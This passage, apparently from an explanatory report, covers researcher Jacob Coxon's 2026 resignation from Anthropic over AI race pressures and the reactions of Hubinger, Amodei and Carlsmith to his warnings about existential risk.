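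Some former allies have stopped trusting Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Their view may partly reflect how strong its models are, since a careless company with weak models would be less dangerous.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself, and that neither was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), his post had more than 150 million views within about two days.

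Coxon was not an early backer. He had worked on pretraining for three years, only four months of that at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but was afraid it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought the people around him were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

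Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders had betrayed anyone, but it supports the view that good intentions may not be enough. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, rather than fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, largely agreed with Coxon about the danger, putting the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

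Amodei was less direct. When Anderson Cooper asked him in a September interview whether he really believed AI could kill all humans, he said that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, according to So8res. Coxon rejected this almost immediately, and his post had accused both OpenAI and Anthropic by name. Amodei may have meant that Coxon had spent most of his career at OpenAI or was worried about the whole industry.

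Coxon also objected to private companies deciding by themselves whether to build such powerful AI. Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic, agrees. He doesn't think any private firm should be able to endanger everyone alive, and he includes Anthropic despite its leaders' good intentions.
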